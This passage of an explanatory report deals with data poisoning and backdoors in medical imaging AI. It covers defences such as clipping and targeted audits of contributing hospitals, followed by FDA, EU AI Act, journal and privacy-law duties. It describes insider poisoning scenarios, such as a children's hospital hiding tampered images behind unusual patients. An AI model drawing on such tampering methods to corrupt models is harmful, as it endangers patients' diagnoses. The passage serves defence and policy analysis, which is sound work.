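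Another option is clipping, which limits a hospital's influence without excluding it. On the skin images, clipping barely reduced performance when every hospital was honest. When the largest hospital attacked, clipping kept the damage from the attack itself to 2.9 points, on top of the 10.4 points lost because that hospital's honest data was missing. But the 2.9 points are an average over attacks meant to reduce accuracy, so they don't show that clipping would stop a backdoor.

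Tolerating unusual data from some hospitals also makes it easier for an attacker to hide poisoning. Someone at a children's hospital could poison its images and expect the developer to attribute any odd results to the patients' age. Comparing the hospital's data with data from other children's hospitals would help, but the project may include only one or two, and for a very rare disease there may be no comparable hospital.

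These tests are therefore safest when used to choose which hospitals to audit. Suppose they flag five of the fifty, four of which just have unusual patients. Checking about 240 images from each of the five gives a 95% chance of finding a poisoned image and takes 1,200 readings, compared with 12,000 for all fifty. This again assumes that the reader recognises poisoned images, so a specialist in children's X-rays should check those from the children's hospital. If the specialist and the hospital's own records support the labels, the developer has good reason to keep the data, even if it looks unusual.

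## What regulators, laws and journals require

Whether any rule requires a developer to keep source labels and audit hospitals depends on where the developer sells the product or, for a research model, publishes the results.

### United States

The FDA publishes its expectations for AI devices mostly as guidance. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, which quotes the agency, this guidance creates no legally enforceable responsibilities. A manufacturer may satisfy the underlying law in another way. In practice the recommendations still matter, because FDA reviewers decide whether a submission contains enough evidence.

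The most relevant guidance is a draft the FDA issued in January 2025. Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*, writes that the 67-page draft covers a product's whole life, including its data systems. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that the draft recommends what to include in a marketing submission and how to design, deploy and maintain the device. In the draft, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe how they collected and labelled their data, and it lists data poisoning and model evasion among the threats to AI devices. The draft sets no poisoning test that a model must pass.

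The FDA planned to finalise this draft by the end of September 2026, but its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put it on the lower-priority B-list. Manufacturers should check which version is current before relying on the draft's wording.

Since 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required manufacturers of devices that can connect to the internet to submit a plan for handling security flaws and a list of the device's software components. The FDA's nonbinding cybersecurity guidance adds recommendations on threat modelling and testing. The required list doesn't cover training data, so it could be complete, and the software free of flaws, even if the model was trained on 250 poisoned X-rays.

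The third document, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is final and covers planned changes to a model. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make to an AI device and how it will assess them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time.

These plans matter for poisoning because they can cover retraining on new images. A good plan could limit which hospitals supply new data and require an audit of each delivery, but one that required only a minimum AUC would not stop a backdoored update.

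Abtahi and colleagues argue that the FDA's approach concentrates on performance drift, a gradual loss of accuracy, and they want mandatory tests of resistance to poisoning before a device reaches the market. Their description is a little too harsh, given the draft's list of threats. But their main complaint holds, because the draft only recommends considering poisoning and doesn't require anyone to test for it.

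### What the EU's AI Act demands of data and models

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. An AI medical device is high-risk if an outside body must assess it under the EU's device regulations. The law firm Taylor Wessing says this covers the vast majority of AI medical devices, including diagnostic imaging software. The main exceptions are certain low-risk devices that manufacturers may certify themselves.

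Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers to have data governance practices that concern, among other things, "data collection processes and the origin of data" (quoted in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* by James Davenport, who leads a working group on the European standards for the Act). A provider is roughly the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. For personal data, the practices must also cover the original purpose of collection. The 2026 version, in RGPD's *Article 10 Data and data governance*, still requires these practices to suit the product's intended purpose.

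The article also requires data sets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors. It doesn't forbid data of unknown origin, but a provider that trained a diagnostic product on a data set like the Kaggle stroke table would have to explain why its practices were appropriate even though the uploader had called the source confidential. That would be difficult, although no court has yet decided such a case under these rules.

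Article 15 covers faults and attacks in separate paragraphs (European Commission, *Article 15*). Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, which would include blurred or badly exposed scans. Paragraph 5 requires providers to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including data poisoning, poisoned pretrained components and adversarial examples. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) makes the same distinction between adversarial and natural causes, and notes that either kind can affect the model, its training data or its input.

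Paragraph 5 opens with attempts by "unauthorised third parties", which leaves it unclear whether insiders are covered. A hospital technician who poisons training data is probably covered, because permission to handle X-rays isn't permission to change how a vendor's model behaves, and the later sentence on data poisoning doesn't specify who the attacker is. A lawyer could still dispute this reading.

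Paragraph 4 also requires manufacturers of systems that keep learning after sale to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This could happen if radiologists copy a model's answer into their reports and the manufacturer then takes new training labels from them.

Abtahi and colleagues write that the AI Act lacks specific requirements for adversarial testing of medical devices. This is defensible if read literally, because Article 15 prescribes no particular test or pass mark. But readers could wrongly conclude that the Act doesn't cover poisoning, which Article 15(5) explicitly mentions. The details will come largely from technical standards, which are behind schedule.

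### When the duties start, and for whom

The delay in the standards was one reason for amending the AI Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones the date for AI in medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education. It may be harder to tell which date applies to a product that ranks emergency patients, because emergency triage is also on the list of stand-alone uses.

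The amendments kept medical devices under the AI Act's high-risk rules. The Parliament had proposed moving them to a part of the Act's annex where most of the Act's duties don't apply directly, but the final text moved only machinery. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) confirms that the industry had wanted to meet the AI requirements through device law alone and that the deal did not allow this.

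Many products will be exempt from the new duties for years. A manufacturer that lawfully sells one unit of a product before the deadline can keep selling that product without meeting Articles 10 and 15, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A chest X-ray product launched in July 2028 could still be on sale in 2035 on these terms. But systems intended for public authorities, which may include products for some public hospitals, have to comply by 2 August 2030. It is less clear whether retraining a model on new images counts as a significant design change.

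The AI Act's duties could also be reduced before they take effect. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where device law already gives equal protection, so that the matching duties in the AI Act can be limited. If Abtahi and colleagues are right that the device regulation has no specific requirement on adversarial testing, it would be hard to show that device law gives protection equal to Article 15's rules on poisoning. Taylor Wessing describes a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 that would make device law the main framework and apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent.

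Article 25 is especially relevant to developers who start from someone else's pretrained model. It requires the provider and the supplier of a model, tool or component to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendments made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine. The duty doesn't apply to suppliers who release components publicly under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. It also doesn't clearly cover a hospital that only supplies images, because the article doesn't list datasets.

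### Journals, checklists and upload rules

A research model not sold as a device may face no check beyond peer review. The TRIPOD+AI checklist includes the source of the data, but it is a reporting guideline that authors have to follow only if a journal enforces it.

Journals apply a stricter test when they retract papers than when they publish them. *Scientific Reports* retracted two of the papers Retraction Watch describes because the "provenance and validity" of their datasets could not be confirmed. It did not have to prove in any of the cases that someone had fabricated the data. Most papers built on the two Kaggle tables would have had trouble passing that test before publication. A retraction has no direct effect on a calculator or clinic that already uses the paper's model.

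Kaggle told Retraction Watch that it removes datasets that break its community guidelines, including those on intellectual property, and that it reviews users' reports daily. It tells uploaders why their dataset was removed and how to appeal. Barnett found that a collection could be removed for violating copyright but not for containing false diagnoses.

According to *Navigating the unseen peril*, some specialist archives are stricter and require an account to download data as well as to submit it. The review also mentions CTA-2090, a voluntary American standard for health care AI that covers bias and the documentation of data sources.

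### Does privacy law shield attackers?

Detecting coordinated tampering requires comparing records across many patients and perhaps many hospitals. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restrict such comparisons. Hospitals that fear breaking these laws avoid large searches, so they never find the evidence that would justify one, which Abtahi and colleagues call a paradox. The main example is the paid fake patients, because their visits are real and the law protects their records like anyone else's.

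In the same article, Abtahi and colleagues acknowledge that both laws allow processing for health care operations and legitimate security interests. They describe the difficulties as "substantive operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers". A hospital needs a formal monitoring protocol and a documented reason. They add that this is their own interpretation and not legal advice.

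Their case also rests partly on a broad reading of the GDPR, which they say requires explicit consent for automated pattern analysis with legal or significant effects. Article 22 concerns decisions about a person based solely on automated processing, and software that flags unusual X-rays for a radiologist to check does not make decisions about a patient's care. Consent is also only one of several legal grounds for using health data.

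However, the concession is too generous in places. One of the legal grounds cited, legitimate interests, isn't open to public authorities carrying out their tasks, so a public hospital may not be able to use it. Another, public interest in public health, needs a basis in EU or national law. A hospital in one country may therefore be free to run a search that its partner in another country can't.

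Privacy law may also require hospitals to check who changes their images. HIPAA's security rule requires them to protect electronic records from improper alteration and to review activity on their systems, and the GDPR requires security measures that protect the integrity of personal data.

How much privacy law hinders the detection of poisoned data depends on the check. A developer can find the one hospital in fifty with far more flagged images than the rest by comparing fifty counts, which identify nobody. Many detectors also work on images without names. The argument that privacy law hinders detection is strongest for checks that require linking identities, such as recognising that the same 300 people are reciting scripted symptoms at several hospitals. In federated learning, the obstacle is mainly the design that the participants chose. Abtahi and colleagues report no case in which privacy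 law delayed the discovery of a poisoned model.

The 2026 amendments help a little in Europe because a new Article 4a lets providers use sensitive data, including health data, to find and correct bias when other data isn't enough. Poisoning aimed at one demographic group would look like bias, so such a check might expose it. But the provider can't give anyone else access to this data and must delete it once the bias is corrected, which could leave a later investigator with little to examine.

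Another opportunity is the European Health Data Space, an EU scheme for reusing health data across all 27 member states. The Commission has until March 2027 to adopt the measures that put it into operation. The scheme requires data to be examined for bias, and Abtahi and colleagues suggest extending this examination to signs of deliberate manipulation.

### Who must check what

The last column shows whether each duty concerns the source (identity), the files (integrity) or the labels (truth).

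| Duty | Who bears it | Binding? | Question addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe data and consider poisoning (FDA draft, 2025) | Manufacturer | No | Identity, partly integrity and truth |
| Plan for security flaws and list software (section 524B) | Manufacturer of a connected device | Yes | Integrity of the software, not of training data |
| Set out future changes and tests (FDA, 2025) | Manufacturer that wants such a plan | Guidance no, though changes outside an authorised plan may need a new submission | Depends on the plan |
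| Govern data and its origin (AI Act, Article 10) | Provider | From August 2028 | Identity, partly truth |
| Resist faults, poisoning and evasion (Article 15) | Provider | From August 2028 | Mainly integrity |
| Agree on information about components (Article 25) | Provider and supplier, with an open-source exception | From August 2028 | Identity, if the agreement covers data |
| Report data sources (TRIPOD+AI) | Authors | Only if a journal requires it | Identity and truth, as the authors report them |
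| Respect other people's rights (Kaggle) | Uploader | Yes, under the site's rules | Partly identity |
| Protect records from alteration (HIPAA, GDPR) | Hospital and others that handle the records | Yes | Integrity |
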